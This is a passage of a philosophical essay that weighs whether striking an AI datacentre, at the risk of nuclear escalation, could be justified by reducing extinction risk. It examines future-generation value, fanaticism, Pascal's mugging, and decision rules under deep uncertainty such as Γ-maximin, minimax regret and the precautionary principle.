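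The same arithmetic implies that the coalition would do even better to start a nuclear war deliberately, since cutting the chance of extinction from 100% to 50% saves 4 billion lives in expectation and the war kills 2 billion. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. On Hurka's account of proportionality, any delay to AI that the war caused wouldn't count as a benefit, because it would come from the ruin of cities and not from achieving the just cause.

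The delay may not last. Survivors would still have textbooks and probably some chips, and in fifty or a hundred years they could build what the raid was meant to prevent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a case for delay in a world where the other dangers are small. In that world, putting off superintelligence by a year would lower the risk from AI by about 1 per cent and raise the risk from natural disasters such as asteroids by only 0.0001 per cent. But a year of recovery from nuclear war is worth much less than a peaceful year, because few people would spend it on making AI safe. If the survivors then lost control of their own AI, humanity would still go extinct, and the nuclear exchange would already have killed 2 billion people.

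Repeated strikes need a larger reduction in extinction risk to justify them. Two strikes carry a combined 36 per cent risk of a nuclear exchange, so together they would have to cut the risk of extinction by 9 percentage points. Three would have to cut it by about 12, which is impossible if the initial risk was only 10 per cent. A coalition that expects to bomb the owner again whenever it rebuilds therefore has to judge the whole campaign, not just the first raid.

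### Adding future generations

So far extinction has counted as 8 billion deaths, which makes it four times as bad as the exchange. Many philosophers think this leaves out most of what is bad about extinction. The best-known argument comes from Derek Parfit and is quoted in Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He says most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because only the second destroys the rest of human history.

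Bostrom estimates that history could include at least 10¹⁶ future lives if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at any one time. This is his most conservative figure, and it excludes minds that run on computers and people living on other planets. He concludes that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives.

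With A at 10¹⁶, the strike needs to lower the probability of extinction by only 4 in 100 million. The raid that failed by a factor of ten now passes by a factor of 125,000. Almost any raid with some prospect of helping would pass, and so would many worse acts.

The result changes again if the exchange could itself cause extinction. If the chance of that is just 0.1 per cent, N rises from 2 billion to about 10 trillion (2 billion plus a thousandth of 10¹⁶). The threshold then rises from 4 in 100 million to 2 in 10,000, or 0.02 percentage points.

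That small chance matters most because the future is so large. In expectation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives is about 5,000 times as bad as the 2 billion deaths, which barely affect the result. The coalition is then comparing two risks of extinction, so the size of the future cancels out. If e is the chance that an exchange ends in extinction, the strike passes when p × r is greater than q × e, whether the future holds 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵⁰.

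Treating extinction as infinitely bad also leaves only the probabilities to compare. Nelson (2024) allows for outcomes of infinite value in a two-option model of nuclear disarmament. If the coalition did so here, any reduction in risk would justify the strike, provided the nuclear exchange could not itself cause extinction. But the exchange might, so the expected harm would be infinite on both sides.

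The result now depends heavily on e. The raid that lowers the risk by 0.5 points does more expected harm than good if e is above 2.5 per cent. If e is at most one in 10,000, as Luke Oman guesses, the raid's expected benefit far exceeds its expected harm. But a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would lose most of the future that extinction would. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that covers both outcomes and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 per century.

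This figure covers a century rather than a single exchange. Dividing it by the chance of a major nuclear war in a century, as estimated by the specialists and superforecasters in Williams and colleagues' survey, gives an e of roughly 0.5 to 2 per cent. The calculation is crude because it mixes different people's estimates. Still, at the upper end of that range, the strike would have to reduce the risk of extinction from AI by about 0.4 percentage points, so the raid that reduces it by half a point barely passes.

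A nuclear war could also make the future worse without ending it. In *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, Rozendal (2019) argues that we should expect catastrophes short of extinction to lower the value of the long-term future. Making all later history 2.5 per cent worse would count as much as a 2.5 per cent chance of extinction. But it is hard to see how the damage could last for a billion years. Even if the war wiped out a thousand years of history, that would be only a millionth of a billion-year future.

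The figure of 10¹⁶ lives also assumes that humanity survives all other dangers. If those dangers add up to a constant 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, people can expect about a hundred more centuries rather than ten million. A is then about 100 billion lives, and the threshold is 0.4 points even if the exchange can't cause extinction. A defender of the larger figure has to argue that the risk will fall almost to zero after the next few centuries, which may be right but is a strong claim to use in justifying a war.

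Discounting has an even larger effect. If a life counts for 1 per cent less with each year that passes before it is lived, the entire future of a steady population of 8 billion is worth no more than about a hundred years of that population today. Future generations then at most double the loss from extinction. Economists often discount in this way, though not necessarily so steeply. In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a benevolent planner who discounts the future would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a long-run extinction risk that looks almost negligible, especially if the discount rate is low and AI brings fast growth. But the coalition would be risking other people's lives rather than giving up income.

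The table shows how much the strike would need to reduce extinction risk under each assumption, assuming a 20 per cent risk of escalation and 2 billion deaths in a nuclear exchange.

| What counts | Fall needed, in percentage points | Is a fall of 0.5 points enough? |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 5 | No |
| Future lives, discounted at 1% a year | At least 2.5 | No |
| Future lives, with a 1% risk of extinction every century from other causes | 0.4 | Barely |
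| 10¹⁶ future lives | 0.000004 | Yes |
| 10¹⁶ future lives, and a 0.1% chance that an exchange causes extinction | 0.02 | Yes |
| 10¹⁶ future lives, and a 2.5% chance that an exchange causes extinction | 0.5 | It breaks even |

### Do people who may never exist count?

In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead says the value of preventing extinction depends on four ethical questions. His answers are that it matters that people exist in the future, that further periods of flourishing do not add less and less value, that future benefits should not be discounted, and that one should maximise expected value in a single gamble with a low probability and high stakes. The enormous figures depend on all four answers. Many people would reject the first, and the last raises problems of its own.

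They object that extinction doesn't harm future people. A person who never exists has no interests and can't be worse off for it. On this view, the reasons to keep humanity going come from the living, who don't want to die and mostly want there to be descendants. A would then be 8 billion deaths plus whatever the living lose by being the last generation.

McMahan replies that this proves too much. Suppose we must choose between a policy that brings small benefits now but a much lower quality of life in the distant future, and one that keeps the quality of life high. Each policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations entirely different people will exist depending on which we choose. The people in the worse future can't complain that the first policy harmed them, since their lives are worth living and they would never have been born without it. Yet choosing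 that policy seems plainly wrong. An act can therefore be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off, and the objection loses its main support.

He also has a positive argument. Most people agree that it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be pure misery, and the natural explanation is that it would be bad for that person. But if existence can harm someone in this way, a good life must benefit the person who lives it, and there is some moral reason to provide benefits as well as to avoid harms.

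One can resist the last step by holding that avoiding misery matters more than creating happiness. McMahan finds it unacceptable to say that creating happiness doesn't matter at all, but he leaves open how much it matters and says that the reason to create it need not be strong enough to override other reasons. He also wants to avoid the "Repugnant Conclusion", that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourishes. He therefore denies that one can always trade the quality of lives against their number, which is what multiplying by 10¹⁶ assumes.

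Another of McMahan's examples counts more directly against the multiplication. Suppose humanity could double the number of future people by settling a second planet. Almost nobody believes that failing to settle it would be as bad as extinction. Yet the two would be equally bad if extinction were bad only because it prevents future lives, since each would prevent about the same number. McMahan explains the difference by saying that extinction would also end the development of human culture and make the lives of the last generation much less meaningful. These losses are serious, but they don't grow in proportion to the number of people who might have lived.

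Bostrom offers the priority of avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and says that it isn't absolute because there are other moral ends. He mainly means it to guide how altruists direct scarce effort. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes even that use, arguing that many other ways of improving the long-term future rival the prevention of existential catastrophe in expected value. Following the rule mistakenly would waste some of a donor's money, but it could lead the coalition to kill 2 billion people for the sake of others who would never have existed anyway.

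Someone can give weight to the future without multiplying by 10¹⁶. Leaving aside the chance that the exchange causes extinction, the half-point raid breaks even when A is worth 80 billion lives, which makes the loss of the whole human future nine times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Readers can roughly test their own view against that figure using Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Anyone who agrees with the majority that the difference between the first two is greater values the future at less than the present population and should reject the strike. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was "very much greater", and if that means more than about nine times, the calculation favours the strike.

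## Should a tiny chance of preventing extinction outweigh a likely catastrophe?

If 10¹⁶ future lives count in full, a raid that lowers the probability of extinction by 4 in 100 million is worth a one-in-five risk of a nuclear exchange that kills 2 billion people. That raid would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Many people think a method that can justify it must be faulty, whatever they believe about AI.

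### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call the view behind this result fanaticism. It holds that for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, there is some larger good that would be worth more even at that probability. The matching view about losses is that we should accept a guaranteed disaster to remove a tiny chance of a worse one, if the worse one is bad enough.

Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism whenever the stakes have no upper limit. Suppose a government can either save 2 billion people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a larger number. The gamble has the higher expected value if that number exceeds 2 × 10²¹, since a trillionth of 2 × 10²¹ is 2 billion. If the chance were a trillion times smaller, the number would only have to be a trillion times larger.

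A small chance of preventing serious harm can justify a sacrifice. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) imagines a woman with a slight cough who misses her mother's birthday party because she might give her grandfather COVID-19. The cough is probably an allergy, so she probably misses the party for nothing, but she still seems right to stay away. It is harder to say whether any probability is too small to justify a large sacrifice.

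Nick Bostrom's short dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), which develops a puzzle Eliezer Yudkowsky had posted online two years earlier, shows how badly things can go when tiny chances of huge gains are given full weight. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger claims magical powers and raises the offer to a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is one in ten quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore a hundred happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

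In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a large enough reward, without offering any evidence that he will deliver it. A coalition that reasoned like Pascal would find it hard to refuse an official who wanted to bomb a building on a flimsy rumour, as long as the official claimed that enough future lives were at stake.

### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

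*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that any general rule that lets Pascal ignore the mugger has implausible consequences. In the paper's story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. That trade looks good, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its holder dies that night.

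Each trade seems to be an improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. One of three things has to give:

- The last ticket really is better than the first. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.
- At some point the holder should refuse to give up 0.1 per cent of the remaining chance, however much more the next ticket offers. They call this timidity.
- Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is still not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

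Few people want to give up transitivity. A government with intransitive preferences could prefer a strike to sanctions, sanctions to doing nothing, and doing nothing to a strike, leaving it with no best option. So the serious choice is between fanaticism and timidity.

Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity is much stranger than ordinary caution. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. The prize is then changed so that a winning ticket saves 10,000, except that one win in a hundred saves only 999. This is plainly better. A second change raises the prize to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in the bad case to 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle gives a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and the bad case saves nobody. On a timid view, this may be no better than the original raffle, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 to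 9.9 per cent. If so, anyone who holds that view must reject at least one of the changes, although each saves ten times as many people in 99 wins out of a hundred and only one fewer in the other.

### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's reply

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) concludes that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. Those who reject it must turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They must also either be inconsistent in how they rank pairs of gambles with the same structure or let tiny differences in probability change their verdicts absurdly.

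His other two objections concern events that nobody can affect. If we reject fanaticism, which of two options is better can depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. Worse, we might know that we would change our ranking whatever historians found out about the distant past, and still refuse to change it now.

Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point about distant galaxies. Suppose one option gives us a far better chance than another of creating far more happy lives. It seems obviously better, and people in a galaxy we can never reach shouldn't change that. But on a timid view, the ranking depends on the total number of lives everywhere. Suppose the first option succeeds only when the distant galaxy is full of people, and the second only when it is empty. The second then slightly raises the chance that anyone exists at all, and in some cases like this a timid view will not rank the first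 option higher.

This objection relies on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected people to two options never changes which is better. Russell shows that separability leads to a contradiction, assuming that only the number of happy lives matters. His proof uses a lottery, W, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. W creates two lives if the first heads comes on the first flip, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on without limit. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but every prize is one life smaller, so W is better than either. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there.

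Russell then links X and Y through one extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes. Each still has the right probabilities when taken alone, but together they always create exactly twice as many lives as W. So X and Y together are both exactly as good as two copies of W and worse than them, which is a contradiction.

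A defender of fanaticism can avoid the contradiction by applying separability only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell grants that restricted principles, with stronger assumptions elsewhere, still support fanaticism. But it is hard to see why distant people should be relevant only when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes. Russell finds neither of the arguments he examines persuasive and says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

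Fanatics also have trouble with lotteries like W. If the prizes grow fast enough, a fanatic values the lottery above every prize it could give. Whatever she wins, she will want to swap it for a new ticket, even one for a slightly worse lottery, which is at least as odd as caring about ancient Egypt.

### Ignoring small chances, or limiting value

The simplest solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, as the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, Pascal could then refuse to hand over his wallet. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon had already suggested a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of fifty-six would die within the day.

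One problem is that a government could change the result by dividing the outcomes more or less finely. Suppose the strike has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a nuclear exchange, and an exchange has a one-in-10,000 chance of ending in extinction. The strike then carries a one-in-50,000 chance of extinction through nuclear war. Buffon's threshold excludes that risk from the calculation if the government treats it as a separate outcome, but not if the government counts it as part of the total chance of extinction, which includes the much larger chance from AI.

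Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which sets aside the very best and worst results of each option, up to some small total probability, and uses them only to break ties. This version no longer depends on labels, but it is still timid, so the objections based on the raffle and the distant galaxies still apply.

*An epistemic defense of rounding down*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, offers a different reason for ignoring small chances. It argues that the limits of our evidence sometimes give us good reasons to round very low probabilities down to zero. This suits the datacentre case well, because no one could tell from an intelligence report whether a raid would lower the probability of extinction by 4 in 100 million or raise it by as much. But the argument wouldn't justify ignoring a tiny probability that we had measured precisely.

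Another response is to say that value has a limit. If each extra happy year or life adds less than the one before, and the total can never pass the limit, then a tiny chance of a good outcome can't become indefinitely more valuable as the outcome gets bigger. But this view again makes our choices depend on distant places. If happy lives in remote galaxies had already brought the total close to the limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness even harder to believe, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less after many earlier ones.

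A ceiling on value might not even count against the strike. Suppose humanity will flourish for a billion years if it avoids extinction. The value of that future would be very near the ceiling, and 2 billion deaths this century would barely lower it. The difference between that future and extinction would still be enormous, so even a small cut in the risk could outweigh the deaths. Limiting how much future generations can add to the loss of the people now alive constrains the coalition more. The raid that cuts the risk by half a percentage point is then disproportionate if the total loss from extinction is less than the break-even figure of 80 billion lives.

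Newer work gives more support to people who reject both extremes. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) argues that some arguments for fanaticism count only against implausible versions of the moderate view, and that the others raise problems for fanatics too. He sees little reason to give up the common-sense view. Tarsney (*Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, 2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

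Tarsney also questions whether caring about distant events is such a defect. In one of his examples, a black hole will destroy the Earth, and humanity can build only one of two escape ships. Physicists think two theories are equally likely. One ship works only if the universe is full of other civilisations, as the first theory implies, and the other only if we are almost certainly alone, as the second implies. Everyone's own chances are the same either way, but it seems reasonable to choose the ship that works if we are alone, because then some civilisation will probably survive whichever theory is true. This example is a good reply to the objection about galaxies and makes a moderate view easier to hold, but it doesn't show where a reasonable gamble becomes a fanatical one.

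Tarsney's permission has practical limits, too. We are very unsure how much good and bad the world contains that we cannot affect, including in the lives of past people and animals. He shows that if this uncertainty is large enough compared with the stakes of a choice, the option with the higher expected value also gives a better chance of reaching any given level of total value, so even people who dislike long shots have reason to choose it. This may well apply to someone deciding where to donate $3,500. It is less clear that it applies to a government that might start a war, because our uncertainty about past human lives alone is in the billions, about the size of the war's death toll. If animals count, the uncertainty is much larger, and the argument might apply to the strike too.

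### Does the objection apply to the strike?

Someone who puts the probability of extinction by AI at 10 per cent is weighing a far larger chance than Pascal's one in ten quadrillion. People wear seat belts to guard against much smaller risks of death. The raid that lowers the risk of extinction by half a percentage point has a one in 200 chance of preventing it, which is also far larger than Pascal's. Calling the raid's supporters fanatics therefore misses their argument. Critics have better objections, such as doubting the estimate or the weight supporters give to future lives.

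The objection applies again when the raid changes the probability only slightly. Suppose it lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 9.9999 per cent, a difference of one in a million. Most people who would refuse to start a war for a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity would also refuse to launch this raid. But the usual ways of ignoring small probabilities, including Buffon's threshold and tail discounting, don't justify refusing the raid, because extinction has a probability of about 10 per cent whether or not the coalition strikes, which is too high for them to exclude.

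The coalition could instead adopt a rule against giving much weight to small *changes* in probability, but Tarsney's main argument against the most general form of anti-fanaticism shows the problem with such a rule. Suppose a committee always prefers saving one more life for certain to a one-in-a-thousand change in the chance of anything else. It will draw one ball at random from an urn of a thousand numbered balls and save the number of people written on it. At first, 5,000 is written on every ball. Someone offers to add one to every ball in exchange for taking a thousand off ball 1, and the committee accepts because the loss has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering. It then accepts the same offer for each of the other balls. By the end, each ball has gained a thousand and lost a thousand, so every ball is back at 5,000, even though the committee considered each of the thousand trades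 an improvement.

The coalition can still refuse to go to war over a small change if the expected harm is too great or if its evidence is too poor to establish the change at all. But it would be circular to dismiss all small changes merely because they are small.

### One strike or the whole policy?

A coalition that enforces a moratorium for thirty years will face many such decisions, and their small effects may add up. Suppose it ignores any change in extinction risk below 0.1 percentage points. It would turn down twenty operations that each lower the risk by 0.05 points, although together they would lower it by a full point. Under the same rule, it would also overlook the escalation risk, which builds up in the same way over repeated strikes.

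This gives anyone who treats small probabilities specially a strong reason to judge the policy as a whole. Someone who simply maximises expected value has less need to, provided they count how each strike changes the effects of later ones.

But supporters of a strike can count only the reduction in risk that permission to strike nuclear-armed states adds to the rest of the policy. If the treaty, the chip controls and the sanctions together reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 3, supporters can't credit the strike with those seven percentage points. The permission may add very little if nuclear-armed states ignore the threat.

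The policy must also be one that the coalition would carry out. A first raid may make sense as the start of a ten-year campaign. But if the members would lose their nerve after the first nuclear alert, the coalition should judge the raid by what it would achieve on its own, even if its leaders sincerely intend to continue.

### When small chances forbid the strike

A fanatic who cares above all about extinction has to consider every way it could happen, including through the war itself. The raid that lowers the risk from AI by one in a million also carries a 20 per cent risk of escalation to a nuclear exchange, which has a one-in-10,000 chance of ending in extinction. The raid therefore adds a one-in-50,000 risk of extinction through nuclear war, twenty times the risk it removes. The fanatic must reject it even before counting the 2 billion deaths. The half-point raid still lowers the overall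 risk of extinction.

A strike could also slightly raise the risk of extinction in ways other than nuclear war. It might make the owner rush its next system, or destroy a datacentre that would have produced an AI that helped humanity survive some later plague. These possibilities are speculative, but a fanatic can't exclude them for that reason while relying on an equally speculative benefit from the strike. With effects this small, the verdict can change whenever someone thinks of another possibility.

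The American journalist Jonathan Schell applied a similar argument to nuclear weapons in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He accepted that nobody knew whether a full nuclear war would kill everyone. But he thought we had no right to gamble, because if we lost, nobody would get another chance. He wrote that the possibility and the certainty of extinction were very different scientifically, but "morally they are the same". He compared the stake to an infinite quantity and argued that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that we should treat nuclear weapons as if we knew that their use would end the species.

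Schell concluded that the world should abolish nuclear weapons. His argument works best when only one option carries a risk of extinction, and he could plausibly see abolition as the way to escape that risk. In the datacentre case, striking and holding back both risk extinction, so a rule against gambling with the species would forbid every option the coalition has.

Schell's rule gives opposite answers depending on which dangers we apply it to. If we treat extinction as certain after any nuclear exchange but leave the risk from AI at 10 per cent, the strike makes survival less likely. If we treat extinction by AI as certain too, only the strike offers any chance of survival. The rule doesn't settle which calculation to use, so even someone who agrees with Schell that extinction is infinitely bad has to go back to the probabilities he wanted to set aside.

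## How can the two risks be weighed if their probabilities are unknown?

The coalition may not know those probabilities. The calculations so far use one assumed figure for each risk and then another. A government that has to decide can't keep changing the figures indefinitely, and the ones it settles on may determine whether it goes to war.

### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. John Maynard Keynes similarly distinguished roulette from uncertain matters such as the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests that AI may also be uncertain in this sense. He asks whether the chance that it does horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that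 anyone has a basis for an answer.

Deep uncertainty is also called Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity, as Weisbach notes in *Introduction: Legal Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2015). It means that nobody can defend a single set of probabilities as the right one. Analysts can often put limits on a probability without knowing where between them it lies, which Sunstein calls "bounded uncertainty". The degree of uncertainty depends on how wide the range is, since 1.99 to 2 per cent is almost as good as a single figure and 1 to 99 per cent gives almost no information. Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that nearly all real decisions involve some uncertainty, because the experts who supply the probabilities can be wrong.

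A range of estimates is sometimes enough to make a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, Sunstein says, the government should go ahead. The engineer Martin Hellman similarly thinks that estimates about nuclear deterrence can be useful even if they are accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. If the strike's smallest plausible benefit exceeded its largest plausible harm, the coalition wouldn't need better figures.

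### A worked example with ranges

In the datacentre case the ranges may overlap too much for that. Suppose, with invented figures, that the coalition's advisers can agree only that the prior risk of extinction by AI (p) is between 0.1 and 40 per cent, that the strike would remove between 10 and 50 per cent of that risk (r), and that the escalation risk (q) is between 1 and 50 per cent. As before, extinction means 8 billion deaths and a nuclear exchange means 2 billion.

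If the coalition holds back, the expected number of deaths is p × 8 billion. If it strikes, the expected number is p × (1 − r) × 8 billion + q × 2 billion. Three combinations of values within the ranges matter most.

| p | r | q | Expected deaths with restraint | Expected deaths with a strike | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 3.2 billion | 3.88 billion | Restraint better by 0.68 billion |
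| 40% | 50% | 1% | 3.2 billion | 1.62 billion | Strike better by 1.58 billion |
| 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 0.008 billion | 1.007 billion | Restraint better by about 1.0 billion |

One way to decide is to compare the highest expected death toll of each option. For restraint, this is 3.2 billion, when p is 40 per cent. For the strike, it is 3.88 billion, with 2.88 billion deaths from AI and 1 billion from nuclear war. This is the first row of the table, where AI is dangerous, the raid achieves little and escalation is likely. By this rule, the coalition should hold back. Decision theorists call the rule Γ-maximin. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, describes it as an extension of maximin, the older rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin itself gives no answer here, because everyone may die whether or not the coalition strikes.

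Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smaller. An option's regret is the number of expected deaths the coalition could have avoided by choosing the other option. Restraint has its largest regret in the second row, where a strike would have saved 1.58 billion lives in expectation. The strike has its largest regret in the third row, where it would cause about 1.0 billion expected deaths for almost no benefit. Under this rule, the coalition should therefore strike.

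Both rules seem cautious, but they lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence because they use different parts of the ranges. The worst-case rule assumes that the raid removes only a tenth of the danger, while minimax regret also accounts for the possibility that it would remove half.

Each verdict also depends on where the advisers drew their limits. If they lower the top of the escalation range from 50 to 15 per cent, the strike's worst case falls to 3.18 billion deaths, slightly fewer than restraint's, and the worst-case rule favours striking. If they lower the top of the range for p from 40 to 25 per cent, restraint's largest regret falls to 0.98 billion and minimax regret favours holding back. Minimax regret also favours holding back if the advisers accept that a raid might make the owner more reckless, so that r could be as low as −20 per cent. An adviser who wanted a particular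 outcome could get it by arguing over the limits, which are usually the figures with the least evidence behind them.

The coalition could treat every value in each range as equally likely. If the three quantities are also independent, the strike saves about 480 million lives in expectation and causes 510 million deaths, so it narrowly fails. But Sunstein calls this approach arbitrary, since people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think them equal. "Equally likely" is also ambiguous. The coalition could instead spread its belief evenly over ratios, so that an escalation risk between 1 and 7 per cent is as likely as one between 7 and 50. The average escalation risk then falls from 25.5 to about 12.5 per cent and expected deaths fall to 250 million, so the strike passes easily.

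Stewart favours combining two tests. The first keeps only the options that are best under at least one admissible set of probabilities, and the second applies the worst-case rule to those. Both options pass the first test here, since the strike is best in the second row of the table and restraint is best in the other two. The second test then selects restraint. The advantage of combining the tests is that fear of the worst case can never lead the coalition to do something that no reasonable estimate supports. But with ranges this wide, the first test removes nothing, so the decision depends entirely on the worst-case rule.

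### Choosing the option less likely to end in disaster

Kavka's rule, to choose the option less likely to end in either disaster, needs no limits. He proposed it in 1980 as the disaster avoidance principle and used it to defend deterrence on utilitarian grounds. He thought deterrence was less likely to lead to nuclear war than disarmament was to lead to domination by the rival superpower, though nuclear war would be the worse disaster. He thought neither expected value nor maximin could very plausibly settle such a choice.

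Kavka returned to the problem in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), where he compared disarmament with a "minimum deterrence" that he considered far better than the superpowers' actual policies. The rule suited his problem because someone can be fairly sure that one event is more likely than another without being able to estimate the probability of either. Lackey also compared probabilities without measuring them, but he reached the opposite conclusion because he considered death tolls.

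The coalition would have to make a harder comparison than Kavka's. It can't simply ask whether AI or escalation is the likelier disaster, because the danger from AI partly remains after a strike. If the two dangers are independent, the strike makes disaster less likely only when

p × r × (1 − q) > q × (1 − p)

If p is 10 per cent and the raid removes a fifth of it, the escalation risk must be below about 2.2 per cent for the raid to lower the overall chance of disaster. Advisers who put the escalation risk at 1 per cent and at 20 per cent would disagree about whether the raid meets that condition. With the ranges above, a strike could lower the chance of disaster from 40 per cent to about 21 per cent or raise it from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent. The ranges therefore don't show whether striking or not striking is less likely to lead to disaster, which is the ranking that Kavka's rule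 needs.

Some people can still make the judgement. Anyone confident that the raid would reduce the risk of extinction by much less than one percentage point can probably reject it, since the risk of escalation from bombing a nuclear power that has promised to retaliate is unlikely to be low enough. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of AI will be just as confident that the raid passes. If p is 99 per cent, a raid that removes only a twentieth of the danger passes unless the escalation risk is above about 83 per cent. So the coalition still has to argue about p, the number it least wanted to estimate.

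The rule also ignores how much worse one disaster is than the other. Suppose a strike would cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent but carry an 11 per cent risk of escalation. Kavka's rule forbids the strike because the chance of some disaster rises from 10 to about 12 per cent, even though expected deaths fall from 800 million to 300 million. Nuclear war and Soviet domination may have been close enough in badness for Kavka's purposes, though McMahan disputed even that. The difference in badness between extinction and a nuclear exchange that most people survive is much larger.

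Results by the philosopher Martin Peterson, which Stewart extends, show that this weakness is hard to repair. Peterson examined a precautionary rule close to Kavka's, on which the option more likely to end in a fatal outcome is worse, and options equally likely to do so are equally good. Suppose two versions of the raid each leave a 20 per cent chance of disaster. The first carries a 15 per cent chance of extinction and a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, and the second reverses these figures. The second is plainly better, but the rule ranks them equal. A tie-breaker would deal with this case, but not with a third version that carries a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 16 per cent chance of nuclear war. The rule ranks the third version below the first because its total chance of disaster is 21 per cent.

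Peterson also showed that a weaker rule, which condemns an option only if it makes catastrophe sufficiently more likely, conflicts with letting other benefits compensate for a greater risk. Defenders of precaution replied that his proofs assumed too much, since real policymakers often can't rank every probability or compare every pair of outcomes. Stewart drops those assumptions and still finds the conflicts. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, likewise finds it hard to reconcile a strict precautionary rule with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. A coalition deciding how much nuclear risk to accept has been asked to make a trade-off, so it needs a rule that allows trade-offs.

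### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known advice for acting when the evidence is poor. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) describes its strongest form, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. The owner of the datacentre can't prove that its AI will be safe, and the coalition can't prove that its airstrike will be safe, so this version seems to count against both. Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that most decisions carry risks on every side, and that anyone who takes precautions against all of them will find every option forbidden, including doing nothing.

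Philosophers have responded by limiting the principle to catastrophes. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) treats a 2006 paper by Stephen Gardiner as the seminal defence of such a version. Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second, since it would be foolhardy to risk your life for another $50.

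Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls's discussion of maximin. A decision-maker should avoid the worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the other option. Gardiner thought climate change met these conditions because the costs of cutting emissions, though large, were manageable compared with the possible damage.

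The datacentre case meets the first condition for both risks but fails the second, whichever option counts as the precaution. Striking gives up the coalition's best chance of avoiding nuclear war, which is worth far more than an extra $50, and restraint gives up a chance to prevent extinction. Rawls also assumed that the cautious option guarantees a tolerable minimum, but neither option does. The choice resembles Gardiner's example with a bullet added to the second option, so without knowing the odds, the coalition has no reason to think that option is the safe one.

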